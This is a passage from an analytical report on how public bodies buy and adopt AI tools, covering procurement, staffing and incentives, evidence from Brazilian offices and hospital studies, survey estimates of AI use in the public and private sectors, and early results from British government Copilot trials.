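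Purchasing is also one of the few points at which a public body can demand evidence about an AI tool's accuracy, bias and handling of data. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls it the "first line of defense" for responsible AI. But suppliers regularly switch on AI features inside products that a public body already has under contract, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge, according to a report on Wired-Gov of an industry workshop. Procurement rules then delay departments that ask permission to use AI but miss the features that suppliers add without asking.

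### The skill to buy well

Rules protect a buyer only if the buyer can judge the product. Stuart Bretschneider, whose work on government computers appeared earlier, argued in the Brookings commentary that contracting out weakens this ability, because an agency that hands over its technology work loses the staff who could tell a good system from a bad one. It can't monitor its supplier, which can then charge more for less. He advised agencies with the demand and the technical ability to adopt new technology themselves rather than contract it out.

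In 2011 the British government set out to break up its huge outsourcing deals, with a presumption against technology contracts above £100 million. According to Think Digital Partners' *A decade after breaking up big IT* (2025), it then came to depend on a few giant cloud companies and never built up the in-house skills to match. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) found only 15 people in the central commercial team managing relationships with the government's largest digital suppliers. Low pay makes it hard to recruit more. The government's AI plan aimed to raise pay for AI jobs to at least 75% of the private rate, which would still leave a gap of up to a quarter (Sanchez-Graells, *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*).

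According to the Wired-Gov report, buyers rarely ask for model cards, developers' descriptions of an AI model's abilities and limits, mainly because most buyers couldn't interpret them. American agencies also learn little from each other. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. None was systematically collecting lessons, such as which contract terms on data or testing had worked, because their policies didn't require it. All four agreed to start doing so.

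Bretschneider's advice needs some adjustment for AI. Departments won't train their own rivals to Claude or Gemini, so they will have to buy the model. But they can keep the in-house skill to test models on their own cases, connect them to their records and switch supplier when a better one appears. The Department of Veterans Affairs relied on similar in-house skill to build its electronic records. Skilled staff would also save time, because a team that understands the product needs fewer months of paperwork to feel safe signing for it.

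### Which rules cost time for little protection

The value of a longer competition depends on what the delay costs. Suppose a tool costs a department £1 million a year and brings £3 million a year in benefits, a net gain of £2 million. Running a standard 24-week competition instead of an 8-week prototype contest delays that gain by 16 weeks, which costs about £615,000. The longer process would have to cut the price of a three-year, £3 million contract by about 20% to break even. That is a large discount to expect on a product with a published price list. If the tool brings no benefit, though, the delay saves money, and a prototype contest would be more likely than written bids to reveal the lack of benefit.

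The long written competition for standard software is therefore hard to defend. So are separate security reviews of the same service by every department, when departments could share one review and each check only its own use. The two-day supplier list does a little to protect fairness, but it sends the buyer back to the start. Letting technology money expire each year seems to cause waste as well as delay. Other obstacles have no legal basis. In *Civil servants must embrace cultural change to improve procurement*, Eke, a researcher at the same think tank as Hill, blames requirements that survive only because officials have always done things that way.

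The data protection review, the publication of awards and the right to challenge them take less time and guard against harms that are difficult to undo. Contracts also need terms for leaving, such as the right to export data and a limit on price rises. Buyers should settle these while the supplier is still trying to win the business. The American $1 deals were quick partly because agencies put off difficult negotiations until their staff already relied on the product. That may be sensible for a cheap trial of a few months, but it is riskier when the trial covers millions of people.

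## What decides whether saved time becomes better service?

Suppose an AI assistant saves half an hour a day for each of 100 caseworkers who work seven and a half hours. Together they gain 50 hours a day, equivalent to six or seven extra caseworkers. But each person gains only 30 minutes, probably a few minutes at a time between tasks. If the office keeps the same staff, targets and flow of claims, it decides as many claims as before, and its costs rise by the price of the tool.

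### Where the half hour goes

If there is a backlog, managers can use the saved time to have each person decide more claims. If there isn't, they can leave posts empty when people retire and have the remaining staff do the work. They can also give staff a new task, such as phoning applicants whose forms are incomplete instead of rejecting them. Each choice requires authority, which in a public office may lie with a ministry or legislature, or depend on a union agreement.

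If managers do nothing, staff keep the time AI saves. Hill warns that when officials take up AI on their own, they may work a little less hard on the same workload while staffing, processes and performance measures stay the same. This is a prediction about the British civil service, not a measurement, but surveys that ask AI users whether their employers now expect more of them can partly test it. An easier day benefits staff and may persuade some of them to stay in the job, but it doesn't shorten anyone's wait for a decision.

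Higher targets don't help either if the delay is elsewhere in the process. If caseworkers can finish 200 claims a day but their supervisors can approve only 180, making the caseworkers 10% faster just lengthens the queue for approval. The office completes no more claims until it moves people into approvals or stops requiring a second signature on simple claims. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) cites research concluding that government AI brings benefits only when routines, structures and culture change. The best long-run evidence for this comes from police departments that bought computers without reorganising.

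### Two offices in Brazil

Lack of training is probably the cheapest obstacle to remove. In *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Gomes (2026) argues that it is also the most important one, based on two offices in the government of Brazil's Federal District, which contains the capital. One handles disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other checks contracts and spending in the economic development department. Staff took a 20-hour course on how the models work, how to write instructions for them and what the law forbids people to paste into them. They used free versions of commercial chatbots, loaded them with the relevant laws, and removed names and case numbers before asking anything.

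| Measure | Disciplinary office, 2023 to 2024 | Spending office, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 17.9 to 14.7 days (−18%) | 34 to 17 days (−50%) |
| Cases handled | 1,752 to 1,581 (−10%) | 256 to 336 (+31%) |
| Main documents | 2.8 per case in both years | 66 to 122 technical reports (+85%) |

The spending office seems to have used the time it saved to produce more, since Gomes reports that its output rose while its team stayed the same. The disciplinary office's results are harder to interpret because its "time" is the number of calendar days between a case arriving and the office finishing with it, and a case presumably spends most of those days waiting. A shorter wait is a real benefit, but it isn't higher productivity. The office handled 171 fewer cases with the same team, and with that 10% drop the queue would probably have shrunk anyway. Gomes calculates that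 the office gained enough capacity for 352 more cases, but that calculation counts days a case spent waiting as days of work.

It did find a new use for its time. It sent 214 notices asking other parts of the health department to correct the practices behind the misconduct it was seeing, up from 28 the year before. Preventing misconduct may well be worth more than judging it quickly, but a count of cases would not measure prevention. Similarly, the value of the 286 recommendations that the spending office made in 2025 depends on how many of them other managers followed, because they aren't binding.

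Neither case shows that the training caused the gains. There was no comparison office. The paper discloses that Gomes designed the course, taught it, managed both offices and signed the report that supplies the first office's results. He also took charge of each office just as the AI method arrived and reorganised how documents moved through it, and he accepts that he can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the course. The paper counts the whole of 2024 as the year with AI, although the Federal District's school of government didn't approve the official course until 22 July. The spending office's 85% rise in technical reports, from 5.5 a month in 2024 to 10.2 in 2025, starts from a weak year. The office issued 6.8 a month in 2023, and the rise from that year is 50%.

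Even 50% is a lot. Training was probably necessary, because free chatbots were already available and staff weren't using them for this work. But the office also had a manager who knew the work, wanted the change and could rearrange the office around it. A government could measure the effect of the course alone by offering it to a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing them with the rest a year later.

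### Job protection, staffing rules and pay

Cutting posts is the most direct way to turn saved time into lower costs, and public employers usually find it harder to do than firms. Job protection mostly delays this saving rather than preventing it. If 6% of staff leave each year and are not replaced, an office of 100 people can shrink to 93 in a little over a year. Shrinking to 77 takes over four years, assuming that people leave jobs that are no longer needed. Job protection therefore matters little for the modest savings from an office assistant, but a great deal for a system that does most of a job.

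Politicians may not want to cut labour costs. *Driving the Next Wave of IT-Enabled State Government Productivity*, by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours wider use of technology, argues that American state governments aim their computer projects at better service because nobody objects to that, while cutting labour costs can provoke opposition. It estimated that states could save as much as $11 billion over five years by aiming at productivity instead. If ITIF is right about the motive, much of the gain from government technology has gone into convenience for citizens, which official statistics mostly miss.

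Unlike job protection, staffing ratios don't weaken as people retire. If the law requires one nurse for every five patients, a ward of 30 needs six nurses on each shift. A note-taking tool that saves each of them 45 minutes in a 12-hour shift frees four and a half hours, over a third of a nurse's shift, but the ward must still have six nurses, so the saved time can only go into care. Licensing has a similar effect when the law reserves a task for a doctor or a qualified teacher, since a tool that could do the task may only assist. Both kinds of rule apply equally to private and public hospitals, so they would slow gains in healthcare relative to insurance, but not in public hospitals relative to private ones.

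Some evidence on labour rules comes from a survey of management. Bloom, Genakos and colleagues (2012), in *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, scored about 10,000 factories, shops, hospitals and schools in 20 countries. Interviewers phoned a middle manager at each, asked open questions about 18 practices and marked each practice from 1 to 5 without telling the manager about the scoring. The practices covered monitoring performance, setting targets and managing incentives, meaning how the organisation hires, promotes and rewards people and deals with poor performers. Manufacturers in countries with strict employment laws scored lower on incentives but not on monitoring or targets.

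This suggests that job protection limits what managers can do about their staff more than what they can find out about the work. Sweden, one of the most unionised countries in the world, had the highest monitoring score. A manager in a unionised office can still find out where the saved half hour goes and redesign the work, but may have to bargain over who does what afterwards.

Unions and formal rules can also help. Staff who have a guarantee against redundancy can tell their managers that a task now takes ten minutes without risking their jobs. The closest evidence comes from the New York nursing homes that gained more from electronic records when they involved staff in decisions, though that study covered involvement in general, not unions. The Brazilian spending office used written rules to spread its methods. The rules set out which material staff could give to a chatbot, how to remove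 personal data and when a person had to review the result. The office also built a separate assistant for each recurring type of case, so that all staff could use good instructions written by one person. Gomes found that practical results overcame resistance faster than arguments did.

Low public pay probably weakens purchasing and also lengthens the delay before saved time becomes better service. The hospitals that saved money from electronic records were mostly in places with plenty of programmers who knew healthcare. A public body that can't match private salaries will struggle to keep the two or three people who can connect a tool to its records and fix it when staff have problems with it. In the management survey, organisations with better-educated managers and workers scored higher, which is consistent with skilled staff making a difference, although good organisations may simply attract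 educated people.

### Rivals, and who keeps the savings

A slow insurer loses customers, but a slow benefits office keeps its claimants because they have nowhere else to go. The office may therefore have less reason to use saved time to improve its service.

Competition is hard to study because well-run hospitals can drive out badly run ones, so the number of rivals is partly a result of management. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by using the politics of hospital closures in England. The central government decides which public hospitals close, and it rarely closes one where it expects a tight election, so these areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. Using only these differences in hospital numbers, the study found that one extra rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4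 standard deviations and survival after emergency heart attacks by 9.7%. The result held after the researchers allowed for other favours the government might do for these areas.

All the hospitals in that study were public, so ownership stayed the same while competition varied. In *Management practices in hospitals*, Lucifora and Prenestini (2023) compared public and private hospitals in seven countries and found public ones about half a standard deviation behind on the same kind of score. One more competitor would close most of a gap that size, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of hospitals.

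Hospitals can compete for patients, but competition makes little sense for tax authorities. Governments could still publish the same figures for every local office, as some countries do for schools. Bloom and colleagues suggest in their survey paper that local competitors help partly by making it easier for owners and regulators to spot underperformance, and published comparisons might provide that benefit without competition.

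Budget-setting can also discourage managers from turning saved time into better service. If a department saves £50,000 from a £1 million budget and the finance ministry then sets next year's at £950,000, the manager has reorganised for nothing. It would be safer to leave the saved time unused. Firms also cut the budgets of divisions that save money, but they can pay a bonus to the person who found the saving.

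England ran something close to an experiment on this. Between 1991 and 1999, general practices could choose to hold a budget for certain planned operations on their patients and keep whatever they didn't spend. The government then abolished the scheme. *The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors* (2006) compares practices that had held budgets with practices that hadn't, before and after the abolition. Once the former budget holders could no longer keep the surplus, their admissions for those operations rose by 3.5% to 5.1%, and by around 8% among the practices that had joined earliest. The estimates that use emergencies and operations outside the scheme as a check are 3.5% and 4.9%.

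So doctors economised when they could keep the money. But the response was modest, about 4%, and sending fewer patients to hospital takes much less effort than redesigning an office. Some of the patients they didn't send may have needed the operation. The same incentive applied to AI could reward a department for cutting corners as well as for saving time, so it would need to be paired with a measure of quality.

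### Errors, delays and human decisions

An official who approves a wrong claim may hear about it from an auditor, a court or a newspaper. When an office takes six weeks over decisions that could take three, the harm is spread across thousands of applicants, and nobody traces it to one official. Officials will therefore sensibly prefer a slow process they can defend. Hill makes a similar point about purchasing, where nobody wants to be responsible for choosing a supplier that the department then can't leave.

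The Brazilian disciplinary office issued far more adjudications when delay had a penalty than it did with AI. In August 2023, before the course, it received a batch of cases that were about to pass the legal time limit and lapse. Staff worked on their days off and issued 69 adjudications that month, compared with about 30 in an ordinary month, and no case lapsed. They couldn't have kept up that pace, but the monthly average rose only from 30.4 to 31.0 in the year with AI.

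Fear of error can keep saved time from becoming better service, mainly because it leads to more checking. A claim might take an hour, with 35 minutes to read the evidence and decide and 25 to write the letter. If an AI tool writes the letter at once and the caseworker spends 10 minutes checking it, the claim takes 45 minutes, and the office can decide a third more claims in the same time. But if a supervisor and a signing officer each spend another 10 minutes on it because they distrust a machine's draft, the claim takes 65 minutes, longer than without the tool.

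The Brazilian spending office required three reviews, by the person drafting, the supervisor and the official who signed. Cases there still finished in half the time, perhaps because the office had always made these checks, so triple review needn't cancel the gain. The official who signs remains fully liable for the document whatever software drafted it, which gives people a strong reason to read carefully and gives some a reason to avoid the tool.

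The law sometimes requires a person to make the decision. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, unless a statute, a contract or the person's explicit consent allows them. Banks have to follow this rule too, but almost every decision a benefits office makes has a legal effect. In the example, an official would still spend 35 minutes reading and deciding, so even if AI wrote a perfect letter instantly, output couldn't rise by more than about 70%. An AI summary of the evidence would cut the reading time but also weaken the protection, because an official who reads only the summary is partly relying on the machine's judgement. Parliaments can change this trade-off by authorising automatic decisions in simple cases, such as approvals that nobody would want to appeal.

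### Is it public ownership, or the work?

Many of these obstacles come from the kind of work and would exist under any owner. If only the kind of work mattered, public hospitals and schools would perform about as well as private ones.

In the survey by Bloom and colleagues, government-owned organisations scored lower on management in every sector, after allowing for country and size. The average gap was 0.14 points, about the same as the gap between American and Swedish management overall. Nearly all of it came from incentives. Public bodies were more likely to promote people for time served, and less likely to retrain or move those who kept doing badly. Lucifora and Prenestini found the same weakness in hospitals. They suspect that hiring and pay rules, strong unions and limited competition contribute to it, but they don't claim that ownership caused the difference, because their data cover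 only 2010 and include little about each hospital's patients.

A gap of 0.14 is also fairly small. Among firms, one extra point of management score goes with about 26% more sales per worker, after allowing for country, industry, equipment and education. If public bodies followed the same pattern, 0.14 points would correspond to about 3%. When Bloom and colleagues tracked the same firms over time, the link was only a fifth as strong, though scoring errors would weaken it in that comparison. Private companies still run by their founder had the lowest scores of any ownership type, including government. Management quality also varies among schools, which are mostly under public control. British schools scored highest among the countries surveyed, possibly because of years of reforms, while American schools scored poorly.

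Results for patients show the opposite pattern to the management scores. *Is There a VA Advantage?* (Chan, Card and Taylor, 2022) compared VA hospitals with private hospitals that treat the same kind of patient. Veterans over 65 can use either. In an emergency, the choice often depends on which ambulance company answers the call, because some companies take veterans to the VA more often than others in the same postcode. Which company responds is close to random, so comparing patients across companies is nearly as good as randomly assigning them to hospitals. The study used 401,319 ambulance rides between 2001 and 2014.

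Going to the VA cut deaths within 28 days by 4.5 percentage points, or 46%, and spending by $2,598, or 21%. The confidence interval on deaths is wide, from 1.1 to 8.0 points, but even a 1.1-point reduction is a large benefit at lower cost. The patients were elderly and had used the VA before, so the result may not carry over to a healthy 70-year-old or to planned surgery. Chan and colleagues cite a study of military mothers who gave birth in both systems, which found that private hospitals spent more and had fewer complications.

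The VA's early electronic records may explain part of its advantage, but it also employs its own doctors and receives money according to its patients' needs instead of for each procedure. Chan and colleagues couldn't test the effect of the records at the VA, because it adopted them before their data begin, so they looked at veterans who used only private hospitals. Before 2010, these patients gained almost nothing from returning to the hospital they usually attended. Afterwards, once federal programmes had paid for electronic records and rewarded coordinated care, returning there improved survival by about 1.9 percentage points. The timing fits the theory that records save lives when patients return to the same organisation, but other things changed in those years, and Chan and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

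Private firms also fail to turn new technology into higher productivity, even in industries with no public ownership, no staffing ratios and many competitors. After 1995, American productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year to 2.2%, while Europe's fell from 2.3% to 1.4%. Much of the difference came from retail, wholesale and finance, which use computers heavily, even though European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices.

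Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, traced this to management. In their model, a firm's return on computing depends on how it handles its staff:

% rise in output from 1% more computing = α + σ × O

Here α is what any firm gets from computers, O is the firm's score for people management (how it promotes, rewards, hires and fires) and σ measures how much computers and people management reinforce each other. If σ is positive, the same computer is worth more in a firm with a higher O. They found that σ was positive, and that people management accounted for most of the extra return that American-owned companies got from computers in Europe.

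The study's most persuasive evidence comes from takeovers. In its data on over 11,000 British workplaces, those bought by American multinationals then got more output from their computers, while those bought by other multinationals did not. The country and industry stayed the same, and usually so did the work. American buyers could have picked workplaces that were about to improve, but they would have had to be better at spotting them than other foreign buyers.

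Public bodies score worst on the practices in O. Together, the two findings imply that a government office should gain less than a comparable firm from the same AI tool, mainly because it has fewer ways to reward people who change how they work. This is an inference, because the data on computing returns cover only companies. The VA doesn't fit it very well, which suggests that a public body can make up for weak individual incentives if its budget rewards the right thing and its own staff help build the system.

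## How far has AI spread in public services and in firms?

Published survey estimates of the share of public workers who use AI range from 30% to more than 70%.

The most detailed survey is the ten-country one from March 2025 described at the start, which the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, published in November 2026. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 74% of respondents had used AI at work and 68% had used generative AI. Of those with experience of generative AI, 79% said it had made them more productive and 29% said it had raised expectations of them at work.

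Two other sources give much lower figures. In a 2025 survey of 1,265 British civil servants by the think tank Re:State, 30% said they used AI in their work, according to Hill. The American programme InnovateUS has trained more than 250,000 public professionals, according to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*. Of the more than 106,000 American public workers on whom it has data, 51% had never used generative AI when they entered its training.

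### Why surveys of public workers disagree

Most of the disagreement probably comes from who answers the surveys. Esnaashari and colleagues didn't weight the answers from their online panel to match the workforce. They also ran the survey only in English, so a Polish nurse had to read English well to take part.

Gallup recruits its American panel at random, so its results give a check on the size of the bias. In late 2025, 43% of public sector employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, Semafor reported. In the Turing survey, about eight months earlier, 70% of American public workers had used generative AI, which is only one kind of AI. The Turing survey's online panel therefore seems to have overstated use in the United States by at least 25 points. The European figure may be just as inflated. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed workers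 in six European countries early in 2026 and found that 32% used generative AI for their job, about half the 65% the online panel gave for public workers in the EU.

The 74% also depends on the mix of countries. South Africans made up a quarter of the sample, and 91% of them had used AI. Without them, the figure is about 69%. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that a second ten-country poll, sponsored by Google, also found that more than 70% of public servants use AI. But that poll included India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, where everyday use is common, so it isn't strong evidence that the Turing figure holds in Europe or the United States.

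Re:State's 30% is for civil servants, who work in administration and policy, whereas over half of the Turing respondents worked in education or healthcare. Among the Turing survey's British respondents, 70% of those in education had used AI, compared with 51% of those in legislation and governance. The second group had only about 80 people, so the 51% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The survey's figures also include people who had tried AI and stopped, about 11% of the whole sample. Differences in the panel and wording, along with chance, could easily account for the remaining gap with Re:State's 30%.

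The civil service figure may be too low, because people who break a rule have a reason to deny it. Of the civil servants who told Re:State they used AI, 59% at least sometimes used tools their department hadn't supplied, which is about 18% of everyone asked. The practice has caused harm in Victoria, Australia, where a child protection worker with no AI training pasted a family's confidential details into ChatGPT to help draft a court report, and didn't notice that the chatbot's text understated signs of danger.

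The InnovateUS figure is probably too low, whereas the Turing one is probably too high, because people entering training are likely to have less experience with AI than their colleagues. Even so, the 49% who had used generative AI is not far from Gallup's 43%. Between 40% and 50% seems a fair estimate for American public workers in late 2025.

Survey estimates of daily use are much closer together. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of American workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks by March 2026. Of those, 30% hadn't used it at all in the previous week, and only 24%, or 13% of all workers, had used it every day. Gallup found 12% using AI daily in late 2025, as did a separate national survey that November, the Real-Time Population Survey run by Bick's team. In the Turing survey's British sample, between 11% and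 19% were daily users. Occasional users may answer yes or no depending on how a question is worded, but daily users will say yes to almost any wording. Daily use is also more relevant to productivity.

### What firms report

Official statistics on firms show much lower shares, partly because most firms are tiny.

| Survey of firms | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, all sizes, May 2026 | 19.8% |
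| US Census Bureau, 250 or more employees, May 2026 | 37% |
| Eurostat, any business purpose, 2025 | about 20% |
| ONS, 10 or more employees, June 2026 | about 35% |
| ONS, 250 or more employees, June 2026 | 49% |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment, November 2025 | 78% |
| NBER, firms in four countries | about 70% |

The American figures are from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Eurostat figure follows from *Mind the Gap*, which reports that 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services and about five times as many used it for any purpose. In Britain, the ONS found that AI use among firms with at least 10 employees rose from about 12% in September 2023. The last figure comes from a survey of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia that the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published, according to Digital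 Watch's *AI productivity gap reveals critical enterprise adoption challenges*.

The wording of a survey question can nearly double the measured share of firms that use AI. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked American firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used it only for tasks such as advertising or accounting. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, found that the share rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, after the Bureau changed the question to ask about "any business function".

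The adoption rate also depends on whether firms are weighted by their number of employees. Suppose nine shops with five employees each don't use AI and one company with 455 employees does. Then 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers are at a firm that does. Employment in the US is somewhat similarly concentrated. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

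Allen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, thinks different samples and units explain most of the variation between surveys, but they can't explain all of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the Census data to estimate that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, also weighted by employment, gave 78%. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 points between the unweighted Census figure and the Atlanta Fed's.

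The rest probably comes from who answers and how much use they think worth mentioning. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks. About one in ten respondents say they don't know, and only about 10% of the firms contacted for the 2026 study replied. Executives, on the other hand, may feel some pressure to present their company as modern. Neither group knows everything that employees do on their own. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, based on interviews with the person in charge of technology at each of 3,500 firms, warns that this method can't reveal unapproved use.

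None of these surveys shows large gains for firms so far. In the NBER survey, nearly nine in ten firms reported no significant effect from AI on productivity or employment over the past three years. That is partly to be expected, because many of these firms can't have used AI for most of that time. In Britain, only about one firm in eight had adopted it three years ago.

Firms also use AI for few purposes. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. British firms that had adopted AI used an average of 1.4 AI tools three years ago and 1.6 now, according to TechRadar's *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which covers workflow changes and staff training, found that most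 firms using AI in the state had made no operational changes to support it. By the standard of the 1990s computer studies, this is a very early stage of adoption.

Industry statistics are slightly more encouraging. Bick and colleagues compared industries in 29 European countries and found that those with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 percentage points more productivity growth in total over periods ending in 2024. They found no such link between 2015 and 2019. They don't claim that AI caused the difference, and industries that were already growing may have bought more of it. This result and the NBER one can both be true if a minority of firms gained a lot, as happened with computers.

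### The same question in both sectors

A fair comparison of AI use in the public and private sectors needs the same unit (workers or firms), date, country and question. Comparing mismatched surveys, such as one of teachers on an online panel and one of firms, can produce almost any gap. Gallup's survey of American workers in late 2025 comes closest to this standard. It found that 43% of public sector employees and 41% of private sector employees used AI at work. But 25% of private sector employees used it at least a few times a week, compared with 21% in the public sector.

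Both figures for frequent use are below the 26% that Gallup gave for all workers, so the split probably leaves out some employees, perhaps those of non-profit organisations, which run many American hospitals. Gallup's breakdown by industry avoids this problem because it groups people by the kind of work their employer does. The late 2025 figures below are from Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, and the daily-use figures are from Gallup's AI indicator.

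| Industry (US workers) | Use AI at least a few times a year, late 2025 | Use it daily, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 44% |
| Finance | 64% | 29% |
| Universities and colleges | 63% | 8% to 17% |
| Professional services | 62% | 24% |
| Schools | 56% | 8% to 17% |
| Government | 41% to 43% | 8% to 17% |
| Healthcare | 41% | 8% to 17% |
| Retail | 33% | 8% to 17% |

Universities and finance had almost identical shares of people who used AI, but a much larger share of people in finance used it every day. Schools were well ahead of the private average on any use, which fits with teachers using chatbots to plan lessons. Healthcare was behind finance but level with private employers as a whole. Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* puts frequent use at 25% among both healthcare and private-sector workers.

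Occupation explains a lot of these differences. In Gallup's data, 66% of people whose jobs could be done from home used AI, against 32% of everyone else. Government's larger share of desk jobs should therefore put it ahead, as it did with computers in 2003. The share of managers and professionals was then about 20 percentage points higher among public employers than private ones. If that gap remains, and those jobs match the ones that could be done from home, public workers should lead by about 7 points on any use and 5 points on frequent use. They actually lead by 2 points on any use and trail by 4 on frequent use. On these assumptions, public workers would be about 5 points behind private workers in similar jobs on any use and 9 points behind on frequent use.

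That adjustment is too large, because teachers and nurses are professionals who can't work from home. The real difference in any use of AI is therefore close to zero, with public workers between 2 points ahead of private workers and 5 points behind. For frequent use, public workers are 4 to 9 points behind.

Generative AI use varies widely by occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed Americans four times between August 2025 and May 2026 about their occupation and the tasks they used generative AI for. About 80% of chief executives used it, compared with 10% of practical nurses (who have less training than registered nurses) and 8% of receptionists. No respondents who collect samples from patients used it for that task. The share of staff who use AI will therefore level off lower in a hospital than in a software company, however willing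 the hospital's managers are. Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells information services to hospitals, found in a survey that 46% of American nurses used generative AI. This is higher than the figure for practical nurses probably because the survey covered more registered nurses, who do more paperwork.

Clerical workers are a more promising group for AI in public services. Several research teams have predicted that clerical jobs are among those AI could help with most, but Bick and colleagues found that clerical workers used AI less than predicted. They suggest that these workers may have weaker technology skills, or that privacy and compliance rules get in the way. Benefit offices employ many clerical workers and handle some of the most sensitive records.

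### Employers behind their staff

Adoption by employers is harder to compare. In the Turing survey, 32% of American public workers said their organisation had adopted AI, and Gallup later found 38% among all American employees. Gallup's figure then rose to 49% by August 2026, so the roughly eight months between the two surveys could explain the whole gap. The Turing fieldwork also came before the $1 chatbot offers to federal agencies. Federal use has since grown but remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

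In Britain, 36% of public workers in the Turing survey reported AI adoption in March 2025, compared with 49% of large firms in June 2026. Large firms are the right comparison because most public bodies are large, but the figures are 15 months apart and adoption was rising quickly. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025) shows that AI use among all British firms rose by 3 percentage points between June and September 2025.

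A real adoption gap is more likely in the EU. Only 19% of public workers there reported adoption, about the same as the share of EU firms using AI, even though public bodies are much larger than the typical firm and ought to be well ahead. In the EU, the gap between staff and employers is widest in education. Schools and hospitals elsewhere show it too:

| Turing survey, March 2025 | Workers who had used AI | Workers whose organisation had adopted it |
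|---|---|---|
| Education, EU | 86% | 22% |
| Education, US | 83% | 32% |
| Education, UK | 70% | 27% |
| Healthcare, EU | 66% | 12% |
| Healthcare, US | 75% | 38% |
| Healthcare, UK | 58% | 33% |

The figures for individual use in the first column are certainly too high, for the reasons above. The adoption figures in the second may be too low, because a nurse, for example, may not know that the radiology department has bought an AI tool. But individual use would still exceed adoption in every row even if the first column were a third lower.

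In firms, too, AI use by employees is somewhat more common than adoption in a business function. Bonney and colleagues found that employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of American firms, while 18% of firms had adopted it in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures are 41% and 32%.

American private employers seem to be ahead of public ones in organising the use of AI. Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government Workers Are Rapidly Embracing AI* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 53% of private sector workers and 37% of public sector workers said their organisation had a clear AI strategy. Among all American employees the share was only 26% in August 2026, so the 53% and 37% figures probably cover only people whose organisation already uses AI.

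| Organisations that already use AI | Frequent users where managers support it | Frequent users where support is low |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 80% | 44% |
| Public sector | 65% | 37% |

Better management would help public bodies but wouldn't close the gap with private firms by itself, since public workers with supportive managers still use AI less often than private ones. The mix of jobs may explain part of the remaining gap. AI use could also lead to support, if managers encourage teams that are already keen.

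Bick and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Mind the Gap*, which compares American and European workers. Differences in how strongly employers encouraged AI statistically explained nearly all of the gap in use that remained after accounting for worker and firm characteristics. Workers were more likely to use AI when their employer encouraged it and supplied a tool, but training did not predict use. That is some evidence against Gomes's view that lack of training is the main barrier in the public sector, although his course was unusually practical and his staff had a manager who wanted them to use AI.

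Depth of use also depends on what staff do with the tool. More than 70% of generative AI users in the Turing survey wrote emails with it, and in every profession they used it least for work directly with the public. The survey also gives some support to Hill's prediction that civil servants would keep the time they saved. Fewer than 20% of users in Britain, the EU and the United States said AI had raised expectations of them, although most felt more productive. Across all American employers that have introduced AI, only 14% of staff strongly agreed in May 2026 that it had transformed how work gets done.

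The overall 29% comes largely from South Africa, where more than half of users reported higher expectations and about half of respondents said their organisation had adopted AI. Employers may raise their demands once they supply the tool. But the South African respondents were also younger and more often worked in technology, the sector where expectations had risen most across all regions combined.

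## What have trials of AI in offices, clinics and classrooms found?

Most people who use AI at work say it makes them more productive. Trials can test this by comparing workers who have a tool with similar workers who don't. The results depend a lot on what researchers measure. In British government offices, for example, three evaluations of the same software over roughly the same months reached three different conclusions.

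### Microsoft Copilot in British government

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 12 government organisations gave it to 20,000 staff. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that these staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Ministers told Parliament that the experiment had "a robust methodology" (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025). Two participating departments also ran their own evaluations. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day (DWP, 2026). The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

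| | Cross-government | Work and Pensions | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Who supplied data | 7,115 users | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 300 users with diaries, 11 people doing timed tasks |
| Main measure | Users' estimates of time saved per day | Time that users and non-users said they spent on eight tasks | Users' estimates of time saved on each task |
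| Headline | 26 minutes a day | 19 minutes a day | No robust evidence of higher productivity |

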